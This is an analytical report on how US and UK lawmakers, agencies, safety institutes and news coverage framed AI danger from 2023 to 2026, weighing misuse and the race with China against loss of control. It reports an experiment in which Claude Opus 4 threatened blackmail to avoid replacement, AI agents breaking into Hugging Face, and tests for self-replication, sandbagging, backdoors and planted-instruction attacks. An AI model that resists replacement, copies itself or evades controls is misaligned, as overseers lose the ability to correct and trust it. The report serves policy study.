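*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held on June 25, 2025. The chair, John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, opened by framing AI as a race. He said the question for the century was whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead in AI, which he placed at the center of a new Cold War. He wanted airtight export controls and a law requiring chipmakers to verify where their advanced chips are.

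Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, was harder to classify because his account of the danger moved from AI itself to China within a few sentences, while his remedy addressed AI itself. He showed a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and then a clip from "The Matrix" in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped human control. He described the machines as a form of AGI, then said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" and that the result would be surveillance and suppression of Americans. The clip doesn't illustrate that danger, since the machines in the film don't work for any government. He also said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until we know it is safe. He promised a bill, which would have bound American companies, requiring AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

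Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, tried to separate the two fears. He told the committee that the United States was in two races. In the race for commercial dominance, it was competing with China for economic, military and political advantage, which he called an ancient game "played with new pieces". The race toward superintelligence was "humanity against time", he said, and leading scientists were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems.

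The distinction is useful because the two races call for different behavior. A country that wants to win the commercial race should speed up and deny its rival the means to compete. Winning the other race offers no protection, because the winner may lose control of what it has built. Beall did not fully separate the two, though. He said superintelligence would be a crisis if any nation developed it, "particularly a hostile Nation" like China, and he warned of such systems "in the wrong hands and without guardrails". He also called for deregulation and acceleration, which fits the commercial race and may make the other one more dangerous.

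His most concrete request was for Congress to set up classified tests to measure the risks of both loss of control and weaponization. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he would also consider a narrow dialogue with China about limits on superintelligence, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. He described an experiment in which the company's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. Emails in the experiment implied that the firm would soon replace Claude and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced, and models from other leading developers behaved similarly in tests. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial. He concluded,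 "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," but the experiment does not support that conclusion.

Clark had some basis for this. American companies were publishing such tests, he said, while Anthropic had found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lacked comparable safeguards against misuse. But the model that attempted blackmail was American, and publishing a problem does not solve it. Clark had made a system-centric danger depend on which country held the system. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him. Clark said no, because companies do this research and publish it, and the more severe risks could come from Chinese models that nobody was watching. "I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn replied. Even so, his next questions included one about red lines for Chinese AI.

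Other members also moved from the danger of losing control of AI to competition with China. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, said that AI systems might soon do their own research and solve problems in ways that people can't control. He then asked how the United States could best harness this ability while keeping it from China. When he asked what red line China must not cross, Beall said it was the point where a system can build its own successors, and that he wanted the US government involved in testing for it. Moran agreed and added that the country had to win the race.

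Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to asking a purely system-centric question. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers. She had spent the earlier part on other matters, including proposed cuts of more than $325 million at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the federal center that tests AI models.

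By a strict reading, Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Moran and Tokuda were the only four of the 14 members who spoke to raise the possibility of AI escaping control. Most of the others asked about chips, energy, jobs or Chinese espionage. Ritchie Torres of New York wanted to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and thought that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for the rest. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit military AI, but he was not very worried about American conduct and said "the concern is China".

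Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suspected that safety and speed conflicted. Clark disagreed and compared safety work to seat belts, which helped sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, thought too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. China had, however, signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which included a sentence on problems of control.

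Loss of control came up surprisingly often in this hearing, given that the committee's subject was China. Members kept describing uncontrolled AI as one more thing to fear from China, which suggests that the two fears merged more than it suggests that one replaced the other. A comparison with the Senate's July 2023 hearing isn't good evidence of a shift in Congress, because a committee on China will talk about China whatever else its members fear. Treating uncontrolled AI as a Chinese threat has a practical drawback, since export controls may keep a dangerous system out of China but don't make the American one safer.

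### What Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025

It is fairer to compare the same people over time. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have set up a Department of Energy testing program for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have had to take part before deploying such a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The program would have offered classified testing and collected data on how likely various incidents were, including loss of control and weaponization by adversaries, the two risks Beall had named in June.

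The list of incidents also includes threats to critical infrastructure and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, so it covers Hawley's older complaints about corporations and workers.

The bill was consistent with what Blumenthal had said at the July 2023 hearing, but it was a change for Hawley. He had asked about Google, Taiwan and Kenya at that hearing, and two years later he backed a bill that would require developers to submit to tests for loss of control. His concern about uncontrolled systems seems to have grown during a period when the displacement hypothesis predicts it would shrink. However, two senators are a small sample, and introducing a bill does not commit other members to it.

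### A survey of every member

*What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post, gives a broader but rougher picture, using AI models to research every member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. GPT-4o scored how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to all of humanity, and how much they focused on China. On the China scale, members scored 0 if they never mentioned the country, 50 if they cited it among other reasons, and 100 if they cited it as the only reason. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the results describe Congress in autumn 2025 or later.

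The author listed 21 members who took AGI seriously (ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders). The author describes seven of them, including six Republicans, as concerned only or mostly about losing a race to China. The other 14, including Blumenthal, Hawley, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran, had shown at least some concern about safety. Claude found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

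If these numbers are roughly right, most members had neither of the fears this history covers, at least about AGI. Among the few who had thought about AGI, concern about China had not replaced concern about safety. But the author found that most members of Congress had China in mind when they spoke about AI.

The exact scores may be unreliable. The author says that they are noisy and that AI wrote much of the code with little checking. Claude also made at least one small error in a quotation. Members who speak often and appear widely online are easier to find than those who ask one good question in a hearing, and Tokuda's entry is based on very few statements. The labels are too simple for mixed views. For example, the author classes Moran as concerned about safety but "still very focused on US-China relations". One reader, who had recently started working in politics, warned that members'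 statements can differ from their beliefs and votes. Because the survey covers one period, it cannot show whether concern about either danger was rising or falling.

### "Engineering our own destruction"

On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The discussion covered a wider range of worries than the focus on rivals its title suggests, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by the office of Rep. Dave Min, a participant. Members brought up pornographic fakes, government data in chatbots, the use of AI in the war with Iran, and AI's energy consumption. Several were uneasy about the hacking ability of Anthropic's new Mythos model.

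Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country, by racing to develop AI, might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He treated the race as a cause of the danger, whereas Torres had treated it as something to win. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had nearly the opposite worry about control. He feared that a model might reach a "moral" conclusion and stop American forces from using lethal force. This fear is also system-centric, since the system would be overriding the people in charge of it, but he would want to address it by making weapons follow orders more reliably.

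A reporter's selection of remarks is weaker evidence than a transcript, and an article with "angst" in its headline may overrepresent the most dramatic ones. The roundtable took place three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so at least Crane was already worried before that incident. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers that he didn't think AI was going to kill anyone in the room. He still wanted the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research", because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

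## How did national security documents and safety institutes describe the danger from 2024?

Agencies have to act on official documents, so these are better evidence of a government's priorities than remarks in a hearing. From 2024 most American national security documents emphasized hostile users and competition with China, though several also covered AI systems that act outside human control. In June 2025 the Trump administration left loss of control out of its description of what the federal testing center would look for, then partly restored it seven weeks later in a broader plan. When the British government renamed its own institute, it used similar language about weapons and criminals, but the institute kept testing for loss of control. Both governments dropped bias more decisively than they dropped loss of control.

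### American documents in 2024

In February 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American firm, finished an action plan that the State Department had commissioned. The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), gave equal weight to two dangers, weaponization and loss of control. (Mark Beall told the House China committee a year later that the country was in two races.) Weaponization, in the passages that TIME quotes, meant using AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. Loss of control meant that advanced systems might outmaneuver their creators. Harris and colleagues attributed it to a failure of alignment, after which a system could become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

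They thought competition between AI laboratories drove both dangers. A laboratory in a hurry might neglect security, which could let a rival steal its model and use it against the United States. It might also neglect safety and lose control of the model. They thought both outcomes would become more likely as more developers acquired advanced AI.

The plan would have started with interim measures for the next one to three years, including export controls on the AI supply chain and mandatory safeguards for developers. The government would use that time to train officials, plan for emergencies and fund research, including work on aligning AGI. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license advanced models, and would write liability rules for accidents as well as weaponization. Treaties would eventually extend the safeguards abroad, and an international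 agency would verify them.

Harris and colleagues used the "AI breakout timeline" to measure the safety margin the rules would provide. This is the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system as good as the best existing one. In their example, regulators would try to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4. The measure suits weaponization better than loss of control, because it estimates how soon a new and possibly hostile developer could catch up but doesn't assess whether the licensed developers can control the systems they already have. The State Department did not endorse the plan, so the plan is mainly evidence of what officials were hearing from a contractor.

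The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), issued on October 24, carried more weight because it gave agencies orders and deadlines. In it, President Biden named "deliberate misuse and accidents" as sources of risk. He told the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body founded after the 2023 executive order, to build a lasting ability to test advanced models before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy".

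The institute also had 180 days to seek early tests of at least two advanced models. Its testers would check whether a model could help with hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The quoted phrase could describe an AI agent that a criminal starts and leaves running, or one that starts such behavior on its own. A test of what the agent can do would look much the same in both cases.

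Most of the memorandum's more specific orders, and most of its deadlines, concerned misuse by hostile users. Biden gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop classified testing for cyber threats, and the Department of Energy 120 days to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats. Several agencies had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. No agency got a classified program for autonomy. Biden also told agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, but interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) appeared only in a list of subjects that the research "may include". The memorandum also warned that the United States could lose ground to "strategic competitors" and devoted a section to foreign spies.

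The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was much less ambivalent in November. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) first recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for the project, the highest federal supply priority, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. It defined AGI as a system that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, but did not explain in the recommendation how anyone would direct or stop such a system.

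All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Congress had created the commission to study the security effects of trade with China, which explains why it thought in terms of a race. That mandate doesn't fully excuse the report's silence about safety, because a government program to build AGI goes well beyond trade policy, and commissioners who felt able to recommend one could have attached conditions to it. They also asked for more experts and enforcement agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, so their remedies were consistently about staying ahead of China.

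The day after the commission sent its report to Congress, the US AI Safety Institute announced a testing taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the announcement as *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The areas it lists are nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and one stated aim is to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The list ends with "and more" but does not mention autonomy. So federal testers were describing their work largely in terms of hostile users while Biden was still president, more than six months before the institute was renamed without the word "safety".

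### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI under both names). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the speech, describes the danger almost entirely in terms of the people who use AI. It introduces a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, partly on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life.

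In the same release, however, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both had reason to reassure staff and partners about the new name, but the institute's original testing plan supports Hogarth's claim, since it listed dual-use capabilities first.

Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) gave the same examples of serious risks: the use of AI "to develop chemical and biological weapons, to carry out cyber-attacks", and to enable fraud and child sexual abuse. But in his last substantive paragraph he turned to future risks. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore it.

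Kyle, the minister who took "safety" out of the institute's name, thus told Parliament in writing that loss of control remained a concern, which the press release did not mention. But the sentence is easy to overrate. He put it at the end of the letter, took it from outside experts and gave the institute no new task because of it, whereas the criminal misuse team already existed.

Kyle was much firmer about what the institute would stop doing. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. Effects on society had been one of the four priorities in the 2023 testing plan, so the renaming did narrow the mandate, mainly by cutting back on a concern that is neither wielder-centric nor system-centric.

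On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he focused on a different threat from the one in the British announcement, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He told the center to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. CAISI would still test models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

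Biden's memorandum had listed the same three risks in the same order about seven months earlier, followed by a fourth, system autonomy, which Lutnick left out. The words "such as" still allowed CAISI to test for autonomy, and a press statement is not binding in the way a statute is. Even so, this is the clearest case in either country of officials dropping a danger posed by AI itself from a mandate while keeping dangers posed by the people who use it.

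"Demonstrable" also sets a standard that is hard to meet for loss of control. Testers can show that a model finds a software flaw or explains a step in making a toxin, but they can't safely show a model permanently escaping human control. They can show behavior that would contribute to an escape, such as a model hiding its abilities during a test, so the word doesn't necessarily exclude loss of control, though an official who wanted to exclude it could cite the word.

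Lutnick gave more space to other countries' AI. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign ones, and look for backdoors, which are hidden features that make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. This fear is wielder-centric because it blames whoever planted the backdoor, but it is technically close to a system-centric one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with backdoors to study how a deceptive model might behave, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them. A method that finds a Chinese developer's backdoor might therefore help find a hidden aim that no developer intended.

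### What the institutes tested afterwards

The British institute's publications support Kyle's claim that its work would continue. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, its researchers released *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for whether an AI agent could copy itself and keep running without permission. The tests covered getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own files, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running for a long time. Given ten attempts at each task, the strongest model tested had a better than 50% chance of succeeding in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The researchers concluded that no model yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though models could already do many of the tasks involved.

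In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. These tests are a fairly pure form of system-centric testing, since a person stealing a model would not usually need the model's help to copy it. The institute also tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Models could do this when told to, but the testers had not seen one do it unprompted. The same report covered chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, so the institute was still concerned with misuse by people as well as danger from AI itself.

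CAISI's published work moved closer to its new instructions. In late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and the British institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They examined the models' abilities in biology and hacking, and also in writing software and doing AI research, skills that might help a system improve itself. CAISI's best-known publication of 2025, released in September, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted for them to find. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

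Those results are useful evidence about misuse, and they also concern a rival, as Lutnick had ordered. They don't prove that CAISI had stopped testing for autonomy, because much of its work with companies was confidential. The testing taskforce of November 2024 also survived. According to a note that NIST added in May 2026, it had kept growing under CAISI and included more than ten agencies. But from the start, its stated purpose had focused mainly on who uses AI rather than on AI itself.

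### Interpretability and control in the AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins "Winning the Race" and which frames AI as a race throughout. The plan called for tighter export controls, including ways to check where advanced chips are, and for efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also called for CAISI to examine whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and whether foreign models contained backdoors. It recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk.

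But one passage of the plan concerned the AI systems themselves. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It proposed a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan did not define "control", but in safety research "AI control" usually means keeping a system from doing harm even if it has the wrong aims. *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, listed "AI interpretability and control research" among the administration's main priorities, along with protecting the supply chain from adversaries. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database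 AGORA, lists interpretability with national security assessments and biosecurity.

The officials gave a military reason. Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake, so understanding them better would let the country use AI more fully. The NSCAI had made much the same argument in 2021. When a general can't predict what a weapon will do, the problem is with the AI itself, and research that solves it might also help prevent a loss of control. But a government that wants usable AI can stop the research once a system is reliable enough for its missions, while one that fears losing control also has to ask how the system would behave if it became far more capable.

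In practice, the plan affected the handling of accidents as well as misuse. Its instructions led NIST to hold a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the resulting report, defines the subject as attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The workshop took place two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so federal interest in systems that misbehave on their own predates that event.

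But President Trump's next major order on the subject left such systems out. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), signed on June 2, 2026, created the category of "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify through a classified process that measures only their ability to hack. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

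Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered hacking, weapons and the evasion of human control. Of these, Trump's order covers only hacking. In its section on crime, the culprit is also a human, since the order directs the attorney general to prosecute anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. A test of hacking ability would still identify many models that could cause harm without being told to, but it would not show whether they were likely to do so.

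The White House finished the voluntary framework in August, weeks after AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public in September. Outsiders therefore could not check whether officials had added anything about uninstructed behavior.

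The vocabulary changed again on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The word that the Obama administration had associated with science fiction now appears in routine federal guidance, where it refers to ordinary AI systems. A search of federal documents for "superintelligence" will therefore show a sudden rise that autumn, which is not evidence of concern about losing control.

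The content changed along with the terms. In October the renamed center published advice for developers with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Because it explicitly excludes misuse, this is the most clearly system-centric definition in these American documents.

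The advice consists of ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, secure the monitoring itself, be able to shut an agent down, strengthen containment before restarting it, and notify the government. A control incident can be much milder than a loss of control, since the operator may stop it within minutes. The three agencies adapted the practices from existing cybersecurity guidance, so they treated a disobedient AI agent somewhat like an intruder in a network. This is good evidence for merger, because security agencies took up the system-centric concern and applied their existing methods to it.

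It is harder to tell what the center itself was testing by then. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried on November 8 as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a version of the same story, adds that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Later that month the center asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability an AI system gives its user, so the draft returns to the question of who might use AI and for what.

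### Laws and reports that kept loss of control

Loss of control still appeared in some official documents in 2025. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, less than two weeks before the American action plan. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed among the possible sources. Developers must also consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, which Trump's 2026 order on hacking does not require.

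California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is closer to Biden's order in what it covers. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold that the order used. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not limit evasion to deception or obfuscation, the only means that Biden's order mentioned.

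The duty to report is narrower. Developers have to tell the state about a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt, would not have qualified on that ground. Even if nobody is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. During the first year of the second Trump administration, California thus wrote into law a more detailed account of uncontrolled AI than the federal government had ever had.

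The *International AI Safety Report* covered the subject in both editions. Governments asked for the report at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. In the January 2025 edition, which Kyle cited to Parliament, 96 experts sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. They broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause loss of control but disagreed about the future. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

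The 2026 edition kept the three categories but covered fewer subjects. Bias was a separate topic among the malfunctions in 2025 but not in 2026, while loss of control kept its own section. The British institute made a similar choice when it was renamed, and the two choices may be related because the institute also provides the report's secretariat.

These counterexamples are not fully independent, because Bengio also chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the European code and so contributed to two of the documents. The reports bind no government, and the governments that nominated experts did not have to agree with them. Senate Bill 53 is stronger evidence because elected legislators passed it, in the state where most leading American AI companies are based. Together, these documents show that loss of control was not generally displaced from official language in 2025. It may still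 have been displaced in Washington, where it disappeared from CAISI's stated tasks in June 2025 and was missing again from the June 2026 order, despite the research passage in between.

The table classifies each document by its wording. "Mixed" means that the document covers both dangers as separate subjects, even if one gets more space.

| Document | Date | Classification | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
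| Harris and colleagues, plan for the State Department | February 2024 | Mixed | Weaponization and loss of control have equal standing |
| Biden, national security memorandum | October 2024 | Mixed, mainly wielder-centric | "System autonomy" is on the testing list, but most deadlines concern misuse |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual report | November 2024 | Wielder-centric (race) | Calls for a race to AGI with no safety condition |
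| NIST, testing taskforce | November 2024 | Wielder-centric | Aims to stop adversaries from misusing American AI |
| *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | January 2025 | Mixed | Separate sections on malicious use and loss of control |
| UK government, press release on the renaming | February 2025 | Wielder-centric | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime |
| Kyle, letter to Parliament | February 2025 | Mixed, mainly wielder-centric | Closing warning about "the models themselves" |
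| U.S. Department of Commerce, Lutnick statement | June 2025 | Wielder-centric | Drops autonomy and adds adversaries' AI |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Mixed | Loss of control is one of four risks that developers must assess |
| *America's AI Action Plan* | July 2025 | Mixed, mainly wielder-centric (race) | Research on interpretability and control, partly for military use |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | Mixed | Covers help with weapons and models that evade control |
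| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Mixed | Keeps its section on loss of control and narrows other subjects |
| White House, Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Wielder-centric | Hacking ability alone decides which models it covers |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, incident guidance | October 2026 | System-centric | Covers actions that no operator or adversary directed |

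## Did news coverage follow the same path?

News coverage followed the same path only in part. Journalists wrote about AI with more alarm after ChatGPT, and in spring 2023 some wrote about human extinction, but they wrote much more often about jobs, deception, privacy and bias. In January 2025 they covered a Chinese chatbot as part of a contest between countries, which is how many American officials had been describing AI for years. Loss of control was therefore probably never the main fear in the press, so no other fear could have displaced it. The most useful counts of coverage stop in October 2024, so they can't show whether the escaped agents of July 2026 changed this.

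### What researchers counted

None of the recent counts cleanly separates misuse from loss of control. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) come closest in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected English-language news published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o summarize the harms that each article linked to AI and sort them into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. An article could count in several categories. They found 12,385 articles that mentioned at least one harm, including 7,983 from American outlets and 2,114 from British ones.

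| Category of harm | Share of US articles | Share of UK articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4% | 36.8% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 10.9% |

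Misuse appears to lead system safety by 11 percentage points in the United States and 19 in Britain. The safety category includes AI that works badly or that nobody can explain, as well as AI that pursues its own goals, so the share of articles about uncontrolled AI was probably well below 20 percent.

The misuse category is just as broad, covering propaganda, scams and fake sexual images as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Allaham and colleagues found very few articles in left-leaning American outlets about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons, the danger that Dario Amodei had stressed to senators. Right-leaning outlets often meant something else by misuse, such as the government using AI to "push a leftist agenda". The study counts races between developers or countries in the socioeconomic category, so it can't show how much coverage was about China.

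*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, covers 27 countries over the same period and has a separate category for existential risk, which includes extinction, loss of control and misalignment. That category appeared in 7.2 percent of 16,312 articles about AI's harms, compared with 18.5 percent for the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people and 25.3 percent for economic risks. GPT-4o was less reliable at this task. Of the 1,060 harms the researchers checked, it had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category, so the 7.2 percent is a rough figure. Both studies drew on the same news database, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

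A bigger problem for testing displacement is that both studies report only one average for almost three years, so a burst of extinction stories in spring 2023 or a later decline would not be visible.

The political breakdown suggests that coverage of misuse did not crowd out coverage of existential risk, because right-leaning outlets gave more attention to both. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets covered existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. In the American part of the six-country study, right-leaning outlets also had the highest share of articles on misuse, at 43.1 percent.

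*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that the language of warning took up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release. It also found more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that didn't explain what the danger was. Readers, and researchers trying to code the coverage, could take such phrases to mean either hostile users or uncontrolled machines.

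Some of the alarm in North American AI coverage reflected the usual negative tone of the region's news. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 about other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33 percent of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions, but so were 41 percent of the North American articles on other subjects. North American AI stories were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, and this gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers accounted for tone.

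The tone of news coverage had begun to change before ChatGPT. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that Fast and Horvitz, who analyzed New York Times coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016, found that it became more critical and more concerned with ethics in the later years. Their data end well before governments began to address the risk of losing control of AI.

### "The End of Humanity"

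The pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of May gave reporters a dramatic story involving famous people. TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its June cover, with the A and I in the last word highlighted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls the cover and a headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots". Its description of the media of the time as "flooded" with doomsday scenarios is a critic's impression.

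A rough search suggests that news coverage rose more slowly and over a longer period. A University of Nottingham blog post from 2023 reports more than 2,000 English-language news items about AI and existential risk since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Interest picked up from around 2017. The press had therefore been writing about the subject for years while the US government treated it as remote.

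Coverage in the most prestigious newspapers was fairly restrained. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasized everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures. A study of the New York Times and two foreign papers from June 2020 to September 2023, summarized in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found that coverage often treated AI's advance as inevitable. Leach found the same belief in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024. The memorable TIME cover was probably not typical of news coverage.

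### Did extinction stories distract from present harms?

Many critics thought even this amount of attention was too much. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. A week later the Washington Post ran an article in which critics compared the claims about extinction to a religion.

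Critics argued that attention is limited, so officials who spend it on hypothetical superintelligence have less for biased algorithms and fake pornography that are already hurting people. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes a version of this argument that also covers money and regulators' effort. Some critics add that the extinction story suits technology companies because it draws attention away from what their products do now.

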